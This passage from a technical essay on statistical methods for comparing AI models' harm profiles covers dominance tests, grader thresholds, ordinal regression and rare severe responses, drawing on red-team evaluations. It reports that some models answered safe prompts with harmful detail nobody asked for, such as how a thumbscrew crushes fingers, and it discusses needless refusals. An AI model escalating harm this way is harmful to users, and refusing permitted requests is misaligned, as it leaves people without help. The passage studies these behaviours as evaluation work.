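A network of pipes can represent the same problem, with p(s) flowing in at each outcome s of the first model and q(t) flowing out at each outcome t of the second. Pipes run only from an outcome to one that is at least as bad. If all the flow gets through, the pairing exists. If not, the bottleneck shows where the first model does worst relative to the second. In the test of whether U dominates V, U's 100 doubly harmful responses are left unpaired because V has no responses as bad. In the reverse test, 100 of V's 200 harmful responses are left unpaired because U has only 100 harmful responses.

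Real profiles can pass this test. Using 2003 data, Arndt and colleagues compared Mozambique's 11 provinces and three larger groupings on five binary measures of child poverty. Dominance required meeting 7,579 conditions, and they found it in 43 of the 91 pairs. Some of those results were fragile. For example, Cabo Delgado province dominated Zambézia in the survey data, but in only 65% of their resamples.

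### From prompts to responses

Hu and colleagues graded both prompts and responses for the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They then compared each response's highest severity in any category with the highest severity of its prompt.

Of the 1,250 responses, 763 (61%) were less severe than their prompts, 447 (36%) were equally severe and 40 (3%) were more severe. Most of the equally severe cases were safe responses to safe prompts. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 89% got a less severe response.

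In 32 of the 40 escalations, the model answered a safe prompt with harmful detail that nobody had asked for. One prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the response explained how it crushes fingers and breaks bones. In the other eight, the model did what a harmful prompt asked and went further. A filter that checked responses only after harmful prompts would have missed the first 32, which were 23% of all harmful responses. None of these 32 was at the highest level of harm, and 29 were at the lowest harmful level.

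About 25% of prompts with sexual content got a response that was also harmful in that category, compared with 7% to 11% for the other three categories.

The follow-up test on six models used prompts from two public collections, XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, and GPT-5 as the grader. The table shows the share of responses with any harm, split by whether GPT-5 labeled the prompt harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Safe prompts |
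|---|---|---|
| grok-4 | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| gpt-5 | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.4% | 8.6% |

These figures are rough. When GPT-5 flagged a kind of harm in the 1,250 human-labelled responses, the human label matched only 23% of the time. Hu and colleagues also say that some of the supposed escalations in the six-model test were accurate historical or educational answers that GPT-5 had graded as violent.

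### What the maximum discards

Scoring each response by its highest severity in any category never contradicts first-order dominance. "Medium or worse in any category" is a closed set, so a model that dominates across all the scales can't do worse on this score. But with two four-tier scales, the score covers only 3 of the 68 closed sets. It ranks U (10% failure rate) above V (20%) because a response with two harms scores no worse than a response with one.

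The maximum also requires each level to be equally severe in every category, because it treats Medium hate and Medium self-harm as equally bad. First-order dominance never compares the two. If Medium self-harm content is as dangerous as High hate content, the maximum understates the risk from a model that mostly fails on self-harm.

In Hu and colleagues' data, ignoring overlap made little difference. Their annotators recorded 146 category-level harms in 141 harmful responses, so at most five responses had more than one kind. Overlap was rare partly because each harmful prompt in the test was harmful in exactly one category. Prompts that mix several kinds of harm might produce far more overlap.

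The maximum also doesn't show which kind of harm occurred. Of the 109 harmful prompts that got harmful responses, 102 got a response with the same kind of harm as the prompt. The other seven got only a different kind, which matters to anyone running a separate filter for each category.

### Combining ordinal and cardinal scales

Some evaluations combine severity tiers with measured quantities. An AI agent's failure might be assigned a privacy tier and also cause an outage measured in minutes. Converting the minutes to tiers discards information, while scoring the tiers as if they were minutes assumes distances between tiers that nobody measured.

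*Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems with *generalized stochastic dominance*. This method considers every utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) that meets two requirements. First, an outcome that is at least as good as another on every scale must get at least as high a value. Second, one improvement must be worth at least as much as another if it is at least as large on every cardinal scale and covers at least the same range of tiers on every ordinal one. One model dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under all these functions. A linear program checks this by searching for the function least favourable to that model.

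For example, suppose one agent causes a 20-minute outage on every run, while another causes no outage on half its runs and a 50-minute outage on the rest. Neither leaks private data. If only the order of the outage lengths counts, the agents are unranked, because the first has outages more often and the second has longer ones. Under generalized stochastic dominance, the first agent ranks better because it averages 20 minutes of outage per run and the second averages 25. If the first agent also leaked data on some runs, the two would be unranked again, because nothing specifies how many minutes of outage are as bad as a leak.

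When none of the scales is cardinal, the method reduces to first-order dominance on several ordinal scales. In general, for one model to dominate another, its average must be at least as good on every cardinal scale, and it must at least weakly dominate on every ordinal scale. These conditions are sufficient only if the scales vary independently within each model. Otherwise, the comparison also depends on how the harms overlap.

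The method uses the cardinal scales as given, so with the tiers held fixed, each extra minute of outage counts the same. It therefore ignores any special aversion to long outages. If a 50-minute outage does more than twice the damage of a 25-minute one, evaluators should either convert minutes into estimated damage first or treat them as ordinal.

Jansen and colleagues tried the method on German survey data covering income, six levels of health and eight levels of education for 100 men and 100 women. Three of the five versions of their test rejected the hypothesis that the women were at least as well off as the men in this sense. Rejecting it doesn't establish that the men dominated, because it's also possible that neither group dominated the other.

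*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to choosing among classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. The paper defines the *GSD-front* as the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates. It compares seven classifiers on 80 data sets, treating accuracy as cardinal and two computing times as ordinal, because times depend on the machine.

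The more familiar Pareto front drops a classifier only if another is at least as good on every measure for every data set, and better in at least one case. It kept all seven classifiers. The GSD-front kept three: random forest, CART (a decision tree) and k-nearest neighbours. These results describe the 80 data sets, and the paper's significance test supports more limited conclusions, for instance that a support vector machine was not dominated by four of the other six classifiers.

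*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) applied the method to language models. The study compared human-written continuations of 50 prompts with those Qwen 2.5 7B produced using five ways of choosing each next word. One automatic quality score was cardinal, and two of the researchers gave ordinal ratings without knowing the source of each text. None of the five methods dominated the human writing, but that result would no longer be statistically significant if more than one prompt were unrepresentative. The study measured quality rather than safety, though the same calculation would work with severity tiers.

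### Harmful help and needless refusals

Evaluators can grade the same response for both harm and unhelpfulness. When Hu and colleagues scored responses for relevance, 19 generic refusals to harmful prompts got the lowest score, even though they were perfectly safe. These two scales don't rank a generic refusal against a thorough harmful answer, but a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative is better than either.

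Over-refusal is different because evaluators measure it on benign prompts and measure harmful help on harmful ones. No response belongs to both sets, so the two outcomes have no joint distribution. Unless the evaluator states a trade-off between them, one model ranks above another only if it is no worse on either set and better on at least one.

In Anthropic's figures for five Claude models, given earlier, this rule ranks four of the ten pairs. It places Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 above both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It does not rank Claude Fable 5.1 against any of the others.

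A trade-off needs two numbers: how common each kind of request is, and how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful response. Suppose users send 1,000 benign requests for every harmful one. Over 10,000 harmful requests and 10 million benign ones, Fable 5.1 would give about 227 more harmful responses than Fable 5 and about 1,000 fewer needless refusals. Fable 5 is then the better choice if one harmful response is worse than about 4.4 needless refusals. (A refusal rate of 0.01% is hard to estimate, so this figure is approximate.)

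People can compare models without agreeing on an exact trade-off. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks that measure several criteria, possibly on separate samples, and let users compare models under any weights from a stated family. With two criteria, checking the two ends of a range of weights is enough, because the difference between the models' weighted totals changes linearly with the weight. If everyone accepts that one harmful response is as bad as some number of needless refusals between 10 and 1,000, Fable 5 comes out ahead at both ends of that range, and therefore at every weight in between.

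## Graders' thresholds and ordinal regression

The comparisons so far take each response's tier as given, but a person or an AI model has to assign it, and graders differ in how bad a response must be before they call it severe. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four annotators rated how harmful the prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). If two such annotators each graded a different AI model, the models' risk profiles could differ widely even if the models behaved identically.

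### From degrees of harm to tiers

Statisticians describe grading with a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Suppose every response has a position on a line from most harmful on the left to least harmful on the right. A grader with four tiers has three *thresholds* on this line, c(1) < c(2) < c(3). The grader calls a response severe if it lies at or to the left of c(1), serious if it lies between c(1) and c(2), and so on. A stricter grader's thresholds lie further to the right.

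An AI model's cumulative share at a cut is then the share of its responses at or to the left of the matching threshold. The share rises if the responses become more harmful or the grader becomes stricter, and the share alone can't show which happened.

The usual way to analyse such data is the *cumulative logit* regression, also called the proportional odds model:

logit P(Y ≤ j) = c(j) − m.

Here Y is a response's tier, so P(Y ≤ j) is the cumulative share F(j). The logit of a share p is the logarithm of its odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The AI model's effect is m, with higher values meaning milder responses. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the formula from the latent variable. If the positions of a model's responses follow a logistic curve (a bell shape with slightly heavy tails) centred on m, the share to the left of each threshold has exactly this form.

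For the invented model A, setting m to 0 and the thresholds to −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39 reproduces its cumulative shares of 1%, 5% and 20%. A stricter grader with every threshold 0.5 higher would record 1.6%, 8.0% and 29.2% for the same responses. These figures look much more like model B's 2%, 8% and 25%. Lowering m by 0.5 and keeping the original thresholds would produce the same figures, so A would seem to have become more harmful.

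Researchers therefore add terms for the prompt and the grader:

logit P(Y ≤ j) = c(j) − m + u + v,

where u is the prompt's tendency to draw out harm and v is the grader's strictness. They usually treat both as *random effects*, which means assuming that the values come from a bell curve and estimating its width. If the same graders rate several AI models, the regression can separate their strictness from the models' behaviour. If each AI model has its own graders, it has to assume that the groups of graders are equally strict apart from chance.

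### Why one effect per model can't show a crossing

The regression gives each AI model a single effect, m, which shifts its log odds by the same amount at every cut. If one model has a higher m than another, c(j) − m is lower for it at every j, so its cumulative share is lower at every cut and it has first-order dominance. The same holds for each prompt and grader, and so for the average over all of them. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) calls this the stochastic ordering property. The fitted regression therefore always implies that one model dominates or that the two are equal, whatever the data look like.

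Models A and C show how misleading this can be. A gave 10 severe responses per 1,000 and C gave 4, but A gave slightly fewer responses rated minor or worse. When a single effect is fitted, A's odds of a worse rating are about 5% lower than C's at every cut. The fit implies about 6.8 severe responses per 1,000 from A and 7.2 from C, the reverse of the actual order.

A does better here for the same reason it won more pairwise comparisons. Testing whether the single effect is zero amounts to a Mann–Whitney test, which gives little weight to differences between rare tiers.

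Replacing m with a separate effect m(j) at each cut makes the crossing visible again. C's odds of a severe response are then 60% lower than A's, the two models' odds are equal at the middle cut, and C's odds of a response that is minor or worse are 6% higher.

But separate effects need much more data. With 1,000 responses from each model, the standard error of the effect at the severe cut is more than five times that of the single effect, because only 14 responses are severe. A's odds of a severe response could plausibly be from 0.8 to 8 times C's. Comparing eight AI models on five levels takes 28 effects instead of seven. When a regression also includes other predictors, *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) warns that the estimates can contradict each other, for instance by giving a severe outcome a higher probability than one that is at least serious.

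One compromise is to estimate separate effects for the AI models while keeping a single strictness for each grader. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* favours another, a "location-shift" regression, in which each predictor has a second effect that pushes the thresholds apart or pulls them together. Two effects per AI model are enough to show one crossing.

### Eight models and two panels

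*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares eight AI models using a cumulative logit regression. Twenty-six people at the data company Appen wrote 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only and half included images. In the first phase, 17 annotators rated four models' answers on a five-level scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". In the second phase, 12 annotators rated the four successor models' answers to the same prompts. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings in total.

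The table shows cumulative percentages, starting from the worst level, calculated from the rating counts in the paper's appendix. They are percentages of ratings, not responses, since each response had 12 or more ratings on average. The last column shows *default refusals*, generic refusals that the study includes in the "not at all harmful" level.

| Model | Extremely harmful | Very harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Mildly harmful or worse | Default refusals |
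|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 9.4 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 26.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 19.1 | 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 22.5 | 37.6 | 53.4 | 62.4 | 2.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 13.6 | 29.2 | 43.4 | 54.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 12.7 | 20.5 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen Omni | 8.7 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 40.0 |

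Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable, because their attack success rates rose by 8 and 10 percentage points. The attack success rate counts any rating of mildly harmful or worse, so it uses only the mildest cut. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o at the other three cuts, and its share of extremely harmful ratings was less than a third of GPT-4o's, so the two profiles cross. The Claude models' profiles also cross, though they differ very little at the worst level. Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni each dominate their predecessors.

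The regression has one effect for each AI model on text prompts and another on prompts with images, so it can produce a crossing only by combining the two. In its estimates, GPT-5 is less harmful than GPT-4o on text prompts but more harmful on prompts with images. By a rough calculation, these estimates imply that both models would receive about the same number of extremely harmful ratings, which is far from what the annotators recorded.

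The estimates are shaky for two other reasons. The paper reports that the fitting procedure did not fully converge, meaning the software stopped before it had clearly found the best fit. The appendix also describes the regression inconsistently, as binary in its text and as cumulative in the caption to its results.

Some attack success rates in the main text also conflict with those in the appendix table. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, the main text gives 0.043 and the table gives 0.30. For Pixtral 12B on prompts with images, the figures are 0.72 and 0.61. The table is probably right, because its overall rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 (0.19 and 0.27) match the rating counts and the reported rise of 8 points.

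The refusal figures are inconsistent too. Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm to their having the highest refusal rates in both phases, but in the paper's own counts GPT-4o refused most in the first phase and Qwen Omni in the second. Putting refusals in the mildest level is reasonable for measuring harm, but it hides the largest change in the study, from GPT-4o mostly refusing these prompts to GPT-5 mostly giving harmless answers.

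The change of annotators is a more basic problem. A regression elsewhere in the appendix lists 29 participants, which suggests that nobody served on both panels. Each AI model also appears in only one phase, so a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could come from the models, the panels or both.

The random effects for annotators account for part of this. The estimated standard deviation of individual strictness is 0.60, so the average strictness of random panels of 17 and 12 people would typically differ by about 0.23. The paper's standard errors for comparing GPT-4o with second-phase models are 0.23 or 0.24, against 0.06 or 0.07 for first-phase models, so they seem to allow for chance differences between the panels. They don't allow for a systematic difference, such as one caused by a change in annotators' training or in what people expect of AI.

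Annotators disagreed most often about whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful, and the apparent decline depends on that threshold. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 13.9% for GPT-5. A second panel that was stricter about mild harm could have produced much of this increase. But such ratings fell slightly from Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni, so this explanation requires that Qwen's responses improved enough to offset the stricter grading.

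### Why average harm is out of reach

An evaluator may also want to know which model does less harm on average. Comparing the models' values of m, the centres of their latent distributions, usually doesn't settle this. Bond and Lang explain why rankings by average usually depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, even when everyone uses the same thresholds.

In one of their examples, 20% of a first group say they are "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In a second group the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%, so it dominates on the reported categories. If happiness is normally distributed in each group and the thresholds are at 0 and 1, these shares determine both distributions. The first has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and the second has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68.

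The second group has the higher mean but also the wider spread, so the curves cross at the 13th percentile. Below that point, people in the second group are less happy than people at the same percentile in the first. Since happiness has no natural unit, an equally valid scale could give more weight to differences among unhappy people. Replacing each value x with −e^(−cx) does this and keeps everyone in the same order. Once c exceeds about 1.75, the first group has the higher mean.

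Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal is always possible when two groups follow the same standard type of curve with different spreads. Only exactly equal spreads prevent it, and estimates from large samples are almost never equal. The cumulative logit regression avoids the problem by assuming equal spreads. In the published version of their paper, they also tested whether different groups use the same thresholds, and consistently rejected that hypothesis.

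The result matters less when the curves cross among harmless responses. The cumulative shares of models A and B fit two logistic curves closely if B's spread is about 15% wider than A's. These curves cross around the 70th percentile, counting from the worst response, where both models' responses are harmless. If "harmless" means no harm at all, that crossing can't affect which model does more harm. A crossing inside the severe tier would matter a great deal, but we can't detect one from the counts because they treat all severe responses alike.

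For life satisfaction, differences within categories seem to matter little. Kaiser and Lepinteur collected both categorical and continuous answers and got nearly identical regression results from the two. It is doubtful that this carries over to harm, because the worst tier of a safety rubric often has no upper limit.

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) suggests recovering some of the missing information from response times, because people tend to answer faster when their happiness is further from a threshold. Evaluators could also time human graders, and a quick verdict of "severe" might indicate that the model's response was well past the threshold.

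### What tiers reveal when thresholds move

Tiers rarely show which model has the higher average, but they can show that one model is milder at certain points in its distribution. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (Kaplan and Zhao, 2023) works out what can be inferred from tiers without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

We can rank each model's responses from worst to mildest and compare the ones 6% of the way through. Only 5% of A's responses are serious or worse, so A's response at that point lies to the right of the serious threshold. For B the share is 8%, so B's response lies at or to the left of it. If both models face the same thresholds, A's response is milder. The same reasoning applies at every point between 1% and 2%, between 5% and 8%, and between 20% and 25%, the gaps between the two models' cumulative shares, but it doesn't show which model's response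 is milder at other points.

The conclusion still holds if B's grader is more lenient than A's at some or all thresholds, because leniency only makes B look better. It can fail if B's grader is stricter. Kaplan and Zhao cite evidence of a similar shift in health surveys, where older adults are somewhat more likely than younger adults to call the same objective condition good health. If older people still report worse health in a survey, the survey therefore understates the difference.

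Kaplan and Zhao compared the mental health of American men in poverty in 2006 and 2008, before and during the Great Recession. Assuming the thresholds didn't change, they estimate that mental health was worse in 2008 at every percentile from the 3rd to the 30th. They couldn't determine from the data which year had worse mental health on average.

A second result concerns crossings. Suppose one grader's thresholds are all higher or all lower than the other's by the same amount. The distance between any two thresholds is then the same for both graders, so it can be used as a common unit of length. C's response at the 0.8% point is milder than the severe threshold, and its response at the 20.5% point is at or below the minor threshold, so the distance between those responses is less than the distance between the thresholds. For A it is greater, so A's harm is more spread out over that range.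 This comparison requires the shift to be constant on the scale used to measure the spread, and it doesn't show which model is safer.

Applied to the Appen ratings, the first result splits the comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in two. If the second panel was at least as strict as the first at every threshold, GPT-5 really was milder at the worst end, for instance between the 1.4% and 5.2% points. GPT-5 really was more harmful between the 19.2% and 26.6% points if the second panel was no stricter than the first. A stricter second panel would therefore strengthen the evidence that extreme harm fell, while weakening the evidence that mild harm rose. (This ignores sampling error and treats each panel as having one fixed set of thresholds, though its members differed.)

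### How consistent AI graders are

AI models now do much of the grading. Using one AI grader for every model avoids a change of panel, but it doesn't ensure that the thresholds are sensible. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence, about each of 5,990 social media comments. They then estimated each comment's hatefulness from the answers. These estimates ranked the comments in nearly the same order as a scale based on human ratings (a correlation of 0.916). But the AI graders had much higher thresholds than people did for the most serious items: dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

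On those three items, the estimated thresholds between answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" were also out of order. Sachdeva and Boudol used a regression that compares neighbouring answers and, unlike the cumulative logit, doesn't force the thresholds into order. Disordered thresholds may mean that graders confuse "agree" with "strongly agree", but they can also appear when graders rarely use a middle answer. Either way, the extra levels aren't working as intended, and merging some of them may help.

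Agreement statistics can miss such problems. On the violence item, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.758. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades AI agents' actions on a severity scale, reports a higher alpha of 0.91 among three AI judges. Yet all three scored every true level 6 case, in which a later step escalated an attack, as level 4. They identified the worst single action but missed the escalation. A risk profile based on their grades would omit those cases from level 6.

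Simple percentages of agreement are worse still. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one judge's safety labels for operational misuse matched those of other judges about 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.02. When nearly every response gets the same label, judges can agree on most responses without flagging any of the same ones. For violence and extremism, the same judge's kappa was 0.64.

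Finer scales are harder to grade consistently. On the nine-level scale for factual errors described earlier, Wang found a weighted kappa of 0.285 between two AI judges, or 0.374 when larger disagreements counted disproportionately more. The judges disagreed systematically on long, hedged answers. A single judge could therefore be stricter or more lenient with a model that writes such answers, so using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee the same thresholds.

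Checks of a grader against human judgments often cover only one threshold. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, used a language model to score harm from 1 to 5, then compared 100 of its scores with two experts' yes-or-no verdicts. When scores of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the language model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, with a kappa between 0.33 and 0.39. This modestly supports the threshold between 1 and 2, but the comparison didn't test the three higher thresholds.

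An AI judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 text summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

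AI graders can also change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that AI judges differed widely in strictness and that their providers changed them without notice. Sachdeva and Boudol compared 33 language models and found that more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). An evaluator who upgrades the grader between two tests could therefore record a drop in harm when there was none.

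Rankings of AI models may stay stable despite considerable disagreement among graders. The three judges in SHARP agreed only moderately on which prompts had produced the most harm, but Abhishek and colleagues found that the ranking of models by tail risk stayed stable when they left out any one judge.

Evaluators can try to fix the thresholds in advance by describing what belongs at each level. The rubric in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* has written anchors at levels 1, 3 and 5 for each type of harm. For treatment instructions, for example, "stop your insulin" is a 5 and advice to try a saline rinse is a 1. The judge must infer levels 2 and 4 from the anchors on either side.

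Evaluators can also estimate graders' thresholds afterwards. When *AGORA* (2026) combines ratings from several AI judges, it gives each judge its own thresholds and reliability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates separate thresholds for each wording of the grading prompt, including one with typing errors. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses regressions that separate a grader's general strictness from any tendency to favour its own answers.

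All these methods need some responses that more than one grader has rated. In the Appen study, the second panel could have re-rated 200 of the first panel's responses without knowing which they were. If all 12 annotators had rated them, the second phase would have had 2,400 more ratings, an increase of about 7%. Those ratings would have given a direct estimate of how far the panels' thresholds differed at each cut.

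## Rare severe cases and sampling error

Most comparisons so far have treated the invented models' risk profiles as known. Evaluators have to estimate real profiles from samples, and the severe tier usually has the fewest responses. Model A gave 10 severe responses in 1,000. If evaluators repeated the test with 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, that count would typically shift by about 3, or nearly a third. Model A's count of responses that were minor or worse, which was 200, would shift by about 13, or only 6%.

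Weighting severe responses heavily magnifies the problem. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, A's 10 severe responses account for about two-thirds of the sampling variance in its total badness. The tier that matters most is therefore often a *sparse tier*, one with too few observed responses to estimate its share well. The calculations below assume independent responses and error-free grading unless noted.

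### Few or no severe responses

Suppose a model gives no severe responses in n attempts. If its true severe rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 1,000 responses is severe, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 0.3%, so the model could still fail severely on one prompt in 334. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 responses if none is severe, or about 47,000 if one is.

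Many evaluations instead report a normal approximation, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary. The table shows two-sided 95% intervals for three severe counts out of 1,000.

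| Severe responses | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 4 (model C) | 0.01% to 0.79% | 0.16% to 1.02% | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| 10 (model A) | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The simulations drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 1, so few of them involved rare events. For rare severity tiers, the intervals can miss the true rate much more often, even in large samples, because their reliability depends on the number of severe responses as well as the total. If a model's true severe rate is 0.1%, 37% of tests with 1,000 responses will contain no severe response, and the normal interval will miss the true rate in all of those tests.

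The bootstrap has the same blind spot. Resampling a set of responses that contains no severe ones will never produce a severe one.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

Most tests of dominance take dominance as the null hypothesis and check whether the data are surprising enough to reject it. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that such a test can reject dominance but cannot establish it, because a small or noisy sample may fail to reject a false null.

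Failing to reject a hypothesis can be misleading, as models A and C show. A gave 10 severe responses and C gave 4, which is evidence against "A dominates C". C gave 210 responses that were minor or worse and A gave 200, which is evidence against "C dominates A". Neither difference is significant at the 5% level, so a test would reject neither hypothesis. Treating that result as confirmation would mean concluding that each model dominates the other.

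Testing a null hypothesis of identical profiles doesn't solve the problem, because rejecting it establishes dominance only if the profiles can't cross. Del Barrio and colleagues call this a hard assumption.

Davidson and Duclos instead take non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it leaves dominance as the only possibility. With tiers, the evaluator tests each cut separately and claims dominance only if one model's share is significantly lower at every cut. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The evaluator can test each cut at the full 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. If the dominance claim is false, the model has no real advantage at some cut, and it will pass the test there at most 5% of the time.

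The table applies this to four claims about the invented models, with p-values from Fisher's exact test. For A and B's severe responses, the test fixes the total at 30 and calculates how often A would have 10 or fewer of them if both models had the same severe rate.

| Claim | Severe | Serious or worse | Minor or worse | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominates B | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
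| C dominates B | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| C dominates D | 0.19 | 0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.54 |
| C dominates A | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Each claim depends on its largest p-value. A narrowly passes against B, and one more severe response from A would have raised the p-value to about 0.07. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, a test with this many responses would detect the difference at the severe cut only about half the time. Raising that to 90% would take 2,500 to 3,000 responses from each model.

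Exact ties are harder to handle because the intersection-union test can establish only strict dominance, meaning a lower share at every cut. C dominates D by the definition used here, which allows a tie at the middle cut. But if the true shares at that cut are equal, the test will pass at most 5% of the time, however large the samples are. An evaluator could instead set a tolerance in advance and show that C isn't worse than D by more than that. With 1,000 responses from each model, the data would rule out a disadvantage of more than about 1.6 percentage points at the middle cut.

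Hammond dominance also depends on the sparse severe tier, because the dominant model's severe share must be no higher than the other model's. It can depend on tiny differences elsewhere too. C's lead of 2 per 1,000 over A at the last point of the H-curve has a p-value of about 0.47. If the true profiles matched the invented counts, evaluators would need about half a million responses from each model for that lead to reach significance.

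### Making a test of dominance more powerful

A null hypothesis of dominance is still useful for refuting a claim. Suppose a developer says that A dominates D. An evaluator can look for any cut where A does significantly worse, but checking three cuts makes a false alarm more likely than checking one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by three, so the evaluator can reject the claim only if A is worse than D by at least about 2.13 standard errors at some cut.

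*Refined moment selection*, a method by the econometricians Andrews and Barwick, reduces this penalty by concentrating on the cuts where the claim could plausibly fail. At the third cut, A gave 150 fewer responses than D and leads by more than seven standard errors. Chance is very unlikely to make A look worse there, so the evaluator can effectively ignore that cut. Even a simple Bonferroni correction for the other two lowers the requirement from 2.13 standard errors to 1.96. The full method calculates the critical value more precisely. (It wouldn't refute the developer's claim here, because A gave only two more severe responses than D.)

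Kaplan and Zhao used both null hypotheses to compare Americans' self-reported health in five categories. In 2006, people with some education after high school had a lower cumulative share at every cut than people with less education. For example, 1.6% reported poor health, against 2.9% of the less educated group. Kaplan and Zhao rejected non-dominance, which is strong evidence that the more educated group dominates in the population.

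The same researchers compared men in poverty in 2006 and 2008. The share in poor health rose from 4.4% to 4.9%, but the share in good health or worse fell from 45.6% to 44.9%. Refined moment selection did not reject dominance in either direction. Yet a Bayesian analysis of the same data gave each direction a probability below 5%.

### The probability of dominance

That Bayesian analysis used a *Dirichlet–multinomial* model, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible profiles before anyone sees the results. A uniform prior treats every profile as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary response to each tier, so A's counts of 10, 40, 150 and 800 become 11, 41, 151 and 801. A computer then draws thousands of plausible profiles for each model. The share of draws in which one model dominates the other estimates the probability that it does.

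A dominates B with a probability of about 96%. A has at most a 6% chance of dominating C, because C probably has the lower severe rate. C has at most a 29% chance of dominating A, because A probably has the lower share at the third cut. So there is at least a 65% chance that the true profiles of A and C cross. This bound is far more informative than a failure to reject either dominance hypothesis.

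The two approaches differ because dominance requires several inequalities to hold at once. The significance test rejects dominance only if there is strong evidence against it at some cut, whereas the Bayesian probability of dominance can be low even when each inequality is plausible on its own.

The prior matters most when a tier is empty. If a model gives no severe responses in 1,000, its expected severe rate under the uniform prior on four tiers is 1/1,004, or about 0.1%. This is reasonable as a precaution, but the prior adds one imaginary response per tier, and these add up when a scale has many tiers. If a model gives 100 responses, all harmless, its expected rate of harm on a two-tier scale is 1/102, or about 1%. On a ten-tier scale with nine harmful tiers, the same 100 responses give a rate of 9/110, or about 8%. Evaluators can avoid this inconsistency by choosing a prior for the most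 detailed scale and adding up its imaginary responses whenever they merge tiers. They should also try a prior that adds much less than one response per tier.

Unequal testing can make one model appear safer even when neither has given a severe response. If one model gives none in 10,000 attempts and another gives none in 1,000, the uniform prior implies a 91% probability that the first has the lower severe rate. That figure comes entirely from the prior and the amount of testing. With equal testing the probability is 50%, so the probability of dominance can't exceed 50%, however far apart the models are in the milder tiers.

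### Why fixed tiers make dominance testable

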